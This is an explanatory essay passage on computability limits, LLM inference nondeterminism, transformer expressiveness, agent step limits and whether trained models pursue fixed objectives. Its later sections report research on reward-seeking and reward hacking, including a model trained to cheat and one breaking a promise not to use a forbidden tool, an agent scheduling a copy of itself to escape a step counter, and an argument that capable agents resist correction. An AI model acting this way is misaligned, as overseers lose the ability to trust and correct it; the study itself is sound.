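This protects the machine against short bursts of faults. *A Turing Machine Resisting Isolated Bursts Of Faults* (Çapuni and Gács, 2012) had already described a machine that survives such bursts if they are far enough apart. To survive longer bursts, the simulated machine runs the same program to simulate a third machine with larger blocks, and so on. Each level repairs damage that is too extensive for the level below. From one level to the next, bursts become rarer much faster than they become longer. By the tenth level, the chance that a burst affects a given place during one simulated step is below ε × 10⁻¹¹.

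The theorem compares this machine with an error-free one that produces a one-symbol answer after t steps. At any time later than

t × (log t)^(α log log t),

the reliable machine displays the same answer with probability at least 1 − O(ε), where α is a constant. The O(ε) means that the chance of a wrong display is at most a fixed multiple of ε, however long the computation was. If α were 1 and the logarithms natural, the machine would be about 1,000 times slower for a million-step computation and about 60,000 times slower for one of 10¹² steps. The input also has to be in an error-correcting code, with blocks that get slightly longer as the input does.

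When the machine is made reliable despite its errors, its behaviour becomes undecidable again. No program can always predict which symbol the reliable machine will most probably end up displaying when it runs T, because T could use that program to predict its own output and then output a different symbol.

Faults can't corrupt the reliable machine's program, because the program is part of its table of rules. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which a universal machine sometimes misreads the code of the program it is running, and analyses which combinations of misreadings change the output. Programs that correct errors as they run can tolerate some misreadings of their own code.

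### Room to repair

Çapuni and Gács mention earlier results on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once according to their neighbours' states. Some can compute reliably even though every cell has a constant chance of failing at every step, because the cells can all make repairs at the same time.

| System | What errors affect | Space | Can it reliably run any program? |
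|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous system (Braverman and colleagues) | The whole state | Bounded | No |
| Recurrent analogue network (Maass and Orponen) | Every unit | Bounded | No |
| Turing machine with a decaying tape (Asarin and Collins) | Every square | Unlimited | No |
| Turing machine with faulty steps (Çapuni and Gács) | Only the current step | Unlimited | Yes |
| Suitable cellular automaton | Every cell | Unlimited | Yes |

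To run any program reliably, a machine needs unlimited space and a way to repair errors as fast as they appear. Digital storage makes repair possible because a symbol that must be 0 or 1 can be restored exactly, whereas if any value were allowed, nobody could tell whether 0.4137 should have been 0.4136. The decaying tape is digital, but its single head can't repair errors as fast as they appear across the tape.

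*Characterization of the Set of Zero-Noise Limits Measures of Perturbed Cellular Automata* (Marsan and Sablik, 2024) gives further evidence that space matters. Marsan and Sablik study which long-run statistics remain possible for cellular automata on an infinite line as the noise in every cell shrinks to zero. For some automata, no program can compute the answer, and the question can be as hard as level Pi-2 of the arithmetical hierarchy. In Braverman and colleagues' bounded systems, by contrast, almost any fixed amount of noise makes the statistics computable.

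Real computers are digital and can repair many memory cells in parallel. Their circuits restore each signal to a clear 0 or 1, and many servers store check bits that let them correct a flipped bit. This makes them more like the machines that survive errors, except that their memory is limited. Hardware errors alone don't make it easy to predict what a program will do.

Errors do weaken guarantees that something will *never* happen. The reliable machine can correct its display after an error, but nobody can undo a button press. Suppose each step has a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of a single fault that presses the button. A computer running a billion steps per second would then have about a 3% chance of pressing it by accident each year, and the chance that it had done so at some point would approach 1 as it kept running. If a press required two independent faults in the same step, the yearly chance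 would be about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. Engineers can make an accident this unlikely, but a proof that the program never presses the button doesn't apply to steps that break the program's rules.

### Why language models vary without sampling

At temperature 0, a language model often produces different text from the same prompt, even when the hardware works perfectly. The text should always be the same, because at this setting the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

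Rounding can change a language model's output. Computers usually store numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time. But 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010. A language model adds up thousands of products at a time, and a different order can slightly change a token's score. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

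The order varies mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The answer to a prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Many people have assumed instead that the order varies because GPU cores finish their work at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results.

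Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

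Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how the variation depends on numerical precision. They ran four models on five mathematics and programming benchmarks with greedy decoding. Each model ran on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The effect was largest for models that reason at length before answering. One of these was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which gave the following results on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems:

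| Number format | Stored fraction bits | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average standard deviation of answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 9.15 percentage points | 9,190 tokens |
| FP16 | 10 | 5.74 percentage points | 5,990 tokens |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy figures look dramatic partly because the benchmark is small. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. But on MATH500, which has 500 problems, the set-ups still produced different text for over 90% of the problems in BF16, a common choice for running language models, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

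Yuan and colleagues also looked at the points where answers diverged. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

### How to restore identical answers

Higher precision makes these changes rarer. LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, stores most of a model's weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and the method used 34% less memory than storing everything in 32 bits.

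Thinking Machines Lab removed the cause by writing kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved version. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, soon adopted the approach.

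Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, show that higher precision can keep differences between GPUs small, while fixing the order of addition can help eliminate them. They ran seven test multiplications on three types of GPU. With LayerCast, which uses higher precision, none of the seven gave identical results on all three types. The differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale, so they would rarely change a token, but they could. The paper's own kernels fix the order of addition and use only operations that give the same result on every GPU. With these kernels, all seven multiplications gave identical results across the three types, and complete models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than with LayerCast. The kernels cover only a model's linear layers, which account for most of the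 arithmetic.

Another method is to find changed tokens and correct them. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches of varying size. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon diverged widely after the first difference. Their system therefore generates tokens quickly in ordinary batches, then recalculates a group of them in a batch of fixed shape. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. In SGLang's deterministic mode, by comparison, a single request needing a reproducible answer slowed a batch of 11 from 931 tokens per second to 415.

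*CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches so that the calculations always have the same shape. Its test used sampling at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed. For each of three models, 32 prompts produced the same tokens when run alone as in a batch of 32, but the answers were at most eight tokens long.

Answers can also vary without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies requests that a server handles one at a time. The server may save its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them later. It then processes fewer tokens at once, which can change the order of the additions and therefore the answer.

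Cooper and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to arithmetic. One model's software automatically inserted the current date into the prompt. When a set of tests ran past midnight, this alone made up to 37.6% of the answers differ between GPUs.

### Noise or a hidden input?

In most of these experiments, the machines made no errors in the sense that the noise theorems require. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a server gives the same outputs whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests. The variation looks random to a user who can't see the other requests, but those requests are part of the input. If we also count the hardware, the cache and the date as input, the system is an ordinary deterministic program, so the theorems about noise don't make its behaviour any easier to predict.

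Hidden inputs affect what a test can show. A developer might test a model at temperature 0 on a quiet server and conclude that it always answers a certain prompt safely. On a busy server, the model could pick the other of two nearly tied tokens and answer differently. If a harmful answer appeared as rarely as "New York City" did, in 8 runs out of 1,000, then 100 independent runs under realistic conditions would miss it about 45% of the time. Repeating the test on a quiet server might never reveal it. Kernels with a fixed order of addition solve this particular problem, because the model then gives the same answer in the test as it does under load.

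Choosing a token is a digital repair step that discards small differences in the scores, much as a circuit restores a drifting voltage to 0 or 1. This is why the answers about Feynman agreed for 102 tokens. But once the model chooses a different token, that token becomes part of the text it reads next, and ordinary decoding has no vote to reverse the choice. A vote among three copies of the model would help less than the rise from 0.37 to 0.97 suggests, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes.

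## What changes when memory and time are limited?

Real computers have a fixed amount of memory. Giving a Turing machine the same limit makes every question about its behaviour decidable, but computing the answer can take longer than the age of the universe. Some of the arguments behind the impossibility proofs still apply, and give lower bounds on the time needed.

### Every run ends in a halt or a loop

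A deterministic computer with M bits of memory, counting everything in it that can change, has 2ᴹ possible configurations. If it receives no new input, it must therefore halt or enter a loop within 2ᴹ steps. So whether it halts can be decided, and so can questions that rank high in the arithmetical hierarchy for Turing machines. For example, a button machine with M bits presses its button infinitely often if and only if it enters a loop that contains a press. Its long-run average is the share of turns in the loop on which it presses.

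If the computer does receive input, a checker can draw a map of the 2ᴹ configurations, with an arrow from each one to the next for every possible input. Some sequence of inputs leads to a press if and only if the map has a route from the starting configuration to a press.

Melo and colleagues accept that real computers are finite, but they argue that checking one would take a much bigger computer, which would need a still bigger one to check it, and so on. This overstates the memory needed. To find out whether a program without input halts, a checker can run two copies of it, one twice as fast as the other. If the program loops, the fast copy eventually catches up with the slow one, and their configurations match. For a program that uses M bits of memory, this takes only about 2M bits.

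The obstacle is time, even for a program that uses little memory. For example, a program could keep an 89-bit counter, which fits in 12 bytes, add 1 at each step and halt when the counter is full. At a billion steps per second, it would halt after about 20 billion years.

### The cost of trying every input

A feed-forward neural network has no loops, so it always halts, but trying all its possible inputs is rarely practical. For example, a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible images.

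Melo and colleagues suggest checking regions of inputs instead. Many networks are built from units that output max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. A unit is "off" when x is negative and "on" otherwise. For all inputs that turn on the same units, the network is a single linear function, so a standard algorithm can quickly check whether any of them gives a forbidden output. But n units have up to 2ⁿ on–off patterns, and each may need its own check.

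Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether such a network can give a forbidden output is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no method can find solutions quickly in every case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula made of m clauses, such as "x or y or not z", and let each variable be an input between 0 and 1. The expression

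1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − (1 − z))

equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, as long as the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. To discourage other values, subtract a penalty of x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The network adds up the clauses and subtracts the penalties. Its output can reach m if and only if some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula, and finding out whether one exists is a classic NP-complete problem. A checker that could quickly confirm "this network never outputs m" for every such network would solve it.

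NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many networks are easier to check. Katz and colleagues checked networks of 300 units from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Their program avoided trying most of the 2³⁰⁰ patterns, although some checks took hours. Later programs handle much larger networks, usually for narrow properties such as "small changes to this image don't change its label".

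### Why no checker can always beat running the program

Bounded halting is the question of whether a program halts within t steps. Anyone can answer it by running the program for t steps. The diagonal argument behind the halting problem shows that no method is always much faster than this.

Suppose a checker C always correctly answers whether program p, when given its own code, halts within t steps, and that C takes fewer than t/2 steps to do so. We could choose a large t and build a program D that contains both C and t. When D receives the code of a program p, it does the following:

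1. Run C to find out whether p, given its own code, halts within t steps.
2. If C returns "yes", loop forever. If C returns "no", halt.

Suppose D is given its own code. If C returns "yes", D loops forever, so C is wrong. If C returns "no", D halts after fewer than t/2 steps plus a few to prepare C's input, which is less than t in total, so C is wrong again. Therefore no such checker exists, and the same argument rules out one that takes 0.99t steps.

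Writing down a limit of t steps takes only about log₂ t bits, so deciding whether a program halts within that limit can require 2¹⁰⁰ steps even when the program and the limit together fit in a few hundred bits. This is true whether or not P = NP. Some programs still allow shortcuts. For example, a checker can tell that the 010101 machine won't halt within a trillion steps without running it, because the machine has no halting state.

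The question becomes harder if the checker has to consider every input. Deciding whether *some* input of at most t bits makes a program halt within t steps is NP-complete if t is no larger than the length of the question. The right input is enough to prove a "yes" answer, but finding it may require a long search.

A similar lower bound applies to memory. If a checker needed noticeably less than M bits to check all M-bit programs, one of those programs could contain the checker and do the opposite of what it predicted. Checking whether any given M-bit program halts takes between about M and 2M bits.

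When a computation has a time limit, a checker can use less memory by taking even more time. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) cites a 2025 proof by Ryan Williams that a computation of t steps needs only about √(t log t) squares of memory. For a trillion steps, that is about 6 million squares, ignoring constant factors.

A gatekeeper with much less computing power than the programs it inspects will therefore be wrong or undecided about some of them. A gatekeeper with more power than the programs can run a copy of each one first. D can't defeat this gatekeeper because D doesn't have enough time to run it. But the copy must receive the same inputs as the real program, and nobody knows those inputs in advance if the program deals with people or the internet.

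### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Löb's theorem implies that two prisoner's dilemma programs will cooperate if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate and can search through infinitely many proofs. A version of the theorem for limited resources covers programs that check only proofs of at most k symbols and defect if none of them shows that the other will cooperate.

Andrew Critch proved that both programs find a proof and cooperate if k, the limit on proof length, is large enough. One might have expected both to defect, because a program can prove that its opponent cooperates only by proving that the opponent's search succeeds, which seems to need a longer proof than any in its own search.

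His theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose a formal system F proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough compared with log k, then F proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof of p(k) is one general argument with k written into it. Since k has only about log k digits, the proof grows much more slowly than k and eventually fits within k symbols.

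The theorem guarantees that a short proof exists but gives no fast way to find it. Even with only two symbols, there are 2ᵏ strings of length k, so trying them all would be impractical for any substantial k.

A length limit also weakens the obstacle to self-trust that Löb's theorem creates for an agent approving its successor. F can't prove that everything it proves is true. But for any statement A and length k, F can prove "if A has a proof of at most k symbols, then A is true" by checking every candidate proof of that length or shorter. If one of them proves A, then A is established. If none does, the statement holds because its condition is false. An agent could trust its successor's short proofs in this way, though the number of candidates to check again grows exponentially with k.

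### Busy beavers

Busy beavers show how long a very small program can run when its memory is unlimited. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with n states, started on a blank tape, can take before halting. No program can compute S(n) for every n. With such a program, we could run any n-state machine on a blank tape for S(n) steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it never halts.

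Alfonseca and colleagues used busy beavers in their 2016 preprint to illustrate how hard containment would be in practice. At the time, mathematicians knew S(n), the most steps an n-state machine can take before halting, only up to four states, where the values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The longest-running five-state machine known to halt took 47,176,870 steps. About 40 others seemed never to halt, but nobody had proved that they ran forever. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that if such tiny machines were beyond analysis, a superintelligence would be even harder to analyse.

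*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. Allen Brady, who had determined S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. An online collaboration, most of whose contributors have no academic affiliation, produced the proof, and the proof assistant Coq has checked it. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), reports that contributors finished a version for the proof checker Lean in July 2026, after one of them used Claude to translate most of it.

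A five-state machine has ten entries in its table of rules, with 21 options for each, so there are 21¹⁰ (about 17 trillion) possible tables. The collaborators filled in each entry only when the running machine needed it, which left 181,385,789 machines to consider. They proved that most of the non-halting machines never halt by finding a set of configurations that includes the starting one, contains no halting configuration, and cannot be left once entered.

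Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them enters a loop after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, which would take over 10³⁵ years at a billion steps per second. The formal proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

The five-state result is consistent with the undecidability of halting. For any finite set of machines, there is a correct list of which ones halt, and a program can decide halting for that set by looking up the answers. Undecidability means that no single algorithm can produce the correct list for every number of states.

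Six states may be far harder. In their preprint, Alfonseca and colleagues gave the six-state record as more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* now lists a machine, found in June 2025, that halts after more than

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10

steps. Here 10↑↑n is a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰. In the new record, the height of the tower is itself a tower, whose height is a third tower. It is physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025).

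No computer could run the record six-state machine to the end. On a tape with one square for each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, any six-state machine would halt or repeat a configuration in fewer than 10↑↑4 steps. The record machine runs for longer than that and halts without repeating a configuration, so it needs a much longer tape. Running times this long depend on the model's unlimited memory.

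Some questions about six-state machines are hard for a different reason. Whether a machine called Antihydra halts depends on a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens when a whole number n is repeatedly replaced with n/2 if it is even and 3n + 1 if it is odd. As of 30 October 2026, 1,303 six-state machines remained unresolved, although AI had helped settle many of the others.

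Larger machines can express harder problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 748-state machine that halts if and only if the standard axioms of set theory (without the axiom of choice) are inconsistent. If those axioms are consistent, they aren't enough to prove the value of S(748).

### What a transformer computes in one pass

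It is also unclear whether today's AI systems are Turing machines in the sense the proofs require. Most language models are transformers, networks that read the tokens in a context window and output scores for the next token. When a transformer processes a token, a mechanism called attention gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. A class of systems is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, some system in the class computes it on inputs of *any* length.

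In one pass, a transformer applies a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. Li and Wang summarise earlier results showing that a single pass can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. A shallow circuit can do a lot of work in parallel but can't do a long series of operations that each depend on the last. The results still hold if the numerical precision or the number of values representing each token grows with the logarithm of the input length.

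*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) shows that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton in one pass on inputs of up to n tokens if its depth and width grow with log n. Doubling the maximum input length therefore takes only a constant number of extra layers.

### What step-by-step reasoning adds

A transformer that writes out its reasoning can use each token as a step in a longer calculation. If it can write a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve any problem in P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of tokens, several constructions can simulate any Turing machine, but each needs some resource that grows with the task.

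Brösamle and Eckstein compare their own constructions with one by Merrill and Sabharwal and one by Jiang and colleagues. The table adds Li and Wang's construction and gives the growth rates for simulating a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s squares of tape.

| Construction | Precision | Context window | Network size | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | log t | t | Fixed | Hard |
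| Jiang and colleagues | t | Exponential in t | Fixed | Ordinary |
| Li and Wang | Fixed | s | Fixed | Hard |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full reasoning | log log t | t | Depth and width grow with log t | Ordinary |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summarised reasoning | log log s | s | Depth and width grow with log s | Ordinary |

Hard attention considers only the highest-scoring tokens, whereas ordinary models use softmax, which gives every token some weight. Brösamle and Eckstein use constructions that are closer to ordinary models in this respect. They calculate that the BF16 number format is precise enough for these constructions in contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

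Li and Wang's construction treats the context window as a queue. Its tokens represent the squares of the Turing machine's tape, arranged in a circle. At each step, the model reads the oldest token and writes an updated version at the end, and the oldest token drops out of the window. To move the machine's head left, the model has to go around the whole circle, so simulating t steps of the machine takes about t × s tokens, where s is the number of squares. The weights stay the same for longer tapes, but the model's position encoding has to change with the length of the window.

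Li and Wang also prove the converse, that a Turing machine with about s squares can simulate a transformer of fixed size with a window of s tokens. In this sense, the context window acts as the tape. A real model has a window of fixed length, so it is a finite-state machine. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 100,000, always picks the highest-scoring token, and uses only the tokens in its window. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill that window, and once a full window recurs, the text repeats forever.

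These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by imitating a search algorithm. Models that periodically replaced their reasoning with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their reasoning in context failed once it passed a certain length. Enlarging those models helped, as the constructions suggest it should, but increasing precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

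### What external memory adds

Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that proofs like these do not justify calling transformers Turing-complete. If longer inputs need a bigger window, higher precision or more layers, the proof describes a family of models, while a company deploys a single model. They therefore fix the model, its window and its precision, and ask what the system can do with different software for managing the text. This software can store a string of any length and select which part the model sees.

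| How the software manages the text | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a summary | At most what a finite automaton can |
| Reads from the front of the stored text and adds one token at the end | The same as a Turing machine whose tape is proportional to the input's length |
| Does the same, but can add two tokens at a time | The same as a Turing machine |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | The same as a Turing machine |

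If a system summarises earlier text, everything it retains about that text has to fit in its context window. Such a system can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical, because it must summarise the first before it reaches the second. This is consistent with Brösamle and Eckstein's result on summarised reasoning, because their models grow with the amount of tape they simulate.

Adding one token at the end of the stored text works like Li and Wang's queue, except that the queue is outside the model, and the model reads only the front of it. Each step removes one token and adds one, so the queue never gets longer than the input. If the model can add two tokens per step, the queue can grow without limit. A model with a two-token window can simulate any Turing machine whose tape length is proportional to the input length.

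The results for two tokens and for external memory come from earlier work by Dale Schuurmans and colleagues. Cui and colleagues note that the evidence for external memory was experimental. A real language model carried out every kind of step a universal machine needs, but there was no general proof of how a transformer does so. They also warn against letting the software do too much of the work itself, because if it can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the model does.

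*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar gap exists between a model and an agent. A fixed transformer with finite precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with an unlimited context window and step-by-step reasoning. Rounding makes its position encodings repeat, and attention weights become so small that they round to zero. Eventually the model can't distinguish a very long input from an even longer one.

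Infinite precision only partly solves this problem. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token before the last in an input of length n changes the scores for the next token by at most a constant times

(ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n.

For two layers, this bound is 500 times smaller at a million tokens than at a thousand. But changing one digit in a sum changes the right answer, however long the sum is. So a model cannot keep a fixed margin between the right token and the other tokens as inputs grow. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether a transformer with infinite precision could be Turing-complete if the margin is allowed to shrink to zero.

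The agent has two transformers, one that decides whether to continue and one that carries out the next step. It also has an unlimited memory and simple tools that copy text to and from it. Each cycle performs one step of a Turing machine and the memory holds the unlimited tape, so both transformers can have fixed size and finite precision.

Qiao and colleagues also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. Each model either answered in one response or worked as an agent that chose an operator, calculated its result and wrote it back to memory. On expressions with 30 operators, the agents were more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points. On short ones, they sometimes did no better or did worse, because every extra step was another chance to make a mistake.

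With GLM4.5-air, the agent was right 83% of the time overall, compared with 73% for a single response. Of the agent's 216 errors, 60 came from choosing operators in the wrong order, 66 from arithmetic, and 90 from cut-off or badly formatted answers. The proof assumes a transformer that never makes such errors. The experiment supports the practical value of external memory, but an agent that fails on one in six of these expressions is far from being able to simulate a Turing machine for a million steps.

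### Agents in loops

A maximum length guarantees that each response from a language model ends, but Melo and colleagues point out that an agent that calls the model in a loop may keep requesting new responses. The judge function may also be unable to assess the agent, because it assesses one response at a time and the agent may never reach a final output.

On a real computer, such an agent still has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but its running time no longer has a useful limit. A response of at most 10,000 tokens ends within 10,000 passes, whereas the general limit for an agent with a megabit of memory is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps.

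Melo and colleagues propose restoring a limit with a counter that covers the whole loop. When the counter reaches its maximum, it forces the agent into a final state, or a small group of states, that no later input can make it leave. They suggest having about 32 such states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. A designer could instead give the agent a penalty for running too long that outweighs any reward it could earn, but this works only if the agent pursues the objective it was given.

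One suggested example of a manageable limit is 2⁸⁰ steps. A supercomputer that performed 10¹⁸ steps per second could finish a run of that length in two weeks. But if the agent receives even one bit of new input per step, there are 2⁸⁰ possible histories after only 80 steps. A step limit makes an agent's alignment decidable but doesn't make it practical to check. A misaligned agent may also do harm well before it reaches the limit.

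The counter also has to cover any process the agent starts or schedules. If an agent stops after 1,000 calls but has scheduled a copy of itself to start the next day with a new counter, the loop continues.

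## Do trained AI systems have a fixed, measurable objective?

A designer can include a penalty for running too long in the training procedure, but training produces a long list of weights, none of which specifies a goal. Researchers can only find out by experiment whether the finished system pursues what its designer rewarded, or pursues anything consistently, and the results so far are mixed.

### Three things called "the objective"

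Suppose a company trains a coding agent by rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests. The training objective is the average reward. A customer who uses the agent counts the bug reports it closes each week. Someone who watches the agent for a month may predict its next action better by assuming it is trying to make the error message disappear than by assuming it is maximising either number. People call all three the agent's objective. Proofs that assume an agent maximises an objective require the one that predicts its actions, which nobody has specified.

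A general-purpose model has more than one training objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that developers train such models in several stages, including text prediction, human feedback and safety training. Each stage has its own objective, and the objectives partly conflict.

### Why reward need not become the goal

In a well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both behaviours earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not determine which one the agent learned. An observer could tell them apart only by moving the coin.

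The way training works explains why this can happen. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an agent takes action a after history h and receives reward r. The training program then changes the weights θ by

Δθ = η × r × ∇ log π(a | h),

where η is a small step size and ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The reward appears in this rule, which runs only during training, and not in the policy π. AIXI, by contrast, has the reward in its formula and calculates every action from it.

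In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that itself searches for actions that do well by some internal standard. They warned that this standard might match the training objective only on the training data. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this process does not require the agent to represent reward, let alone seek it.

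Maier and colleagues give a more general reason to expect a gap. They call the belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective the "objective satisfaction assumption", and list three errors that make it false. Suppose the best possible classifier mislabels 1% of new images, the best network of a given size mislabels 2%, the network of that size that best fits the training images mislabels 5%, and the network that training finds mislabels 6%. Of the 5-point gap between the first and the last, 1 point comes from the network's limited size, 3 from the limited data and 1 from the imperfect search.

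They treat each part as at least zero, but the part for imperfect search can be negative, because stopping training early sometimes gives better results on new images. The total can't be negative. In practice it is never exactly zero either, but that is a weak conclusion, since one mislabelled image makes it true. More importantly, limited data can change *what* a network learns. A network that sees insects mainly on leaves may learn to recognise leaves, just as the agent in the game learned to run right.

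### When a model does seek reward

Turner's argument doesn't rule out that a model could learn to seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in models from an OpenAI training run. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores its work.

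The researchers change a model's beliefs about what graders reward and what its developer prefers by training two copies of it on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's texts, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's texts reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the difference, called the "grader gap", is 50 percentage points. A model that follows neither preference has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap.

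Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of o3 from a capability training run, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether it kept its promise in the late version than in the early one.

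As a check, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. So reward doesn't have to become a model's goal, but training can push a model toward that. Even then, the goal isn't a fixed function of the outcome, because the same program scores well or badly depending on who the model thinks is grading it. The measure also doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

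### Goodhart's law

Even a model that pursued its training objective perfectly could fail its developers, because the objective is only a proxy for what they want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The standard example in AI is an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of finishing the race.

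Suppose a developer generates many racing policies at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Each policy's true worth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and its score normally equals its worth. But one policy in a thousand finds a loop that scores 100 and is worth nothing.

| Policies tried | Average score of the winner | Average true worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
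| 10 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 66.9 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | Less than 0.001 |

A moderate search helps because it usually finds a good policy before it finds the loop. A longer search almost always ends with the loop, even though the score keeps rising.

Maier and colleagues draw on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about when optimising a proxy score stops improving true worth. The outcome depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common for the true worth or for the discrepancy, which is the proxy score minus the true worth. If they are more common for the true worth, optimising the proxy remains useful. As extreme discrepancies become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the expected true worth falls without limit. The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions.

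From this, Maier and colleagues argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI:

1. No formula captures what developers want, so every objective is a proxy.
2. The discrepancy can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out, so extreme discrepancies are likely.
3. Nobody can calculate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful.
4. Capable agents would tend to resist correction, so passing that point could be irreversible.
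5. Developers should therefore stop early, or restrict the size of their models.

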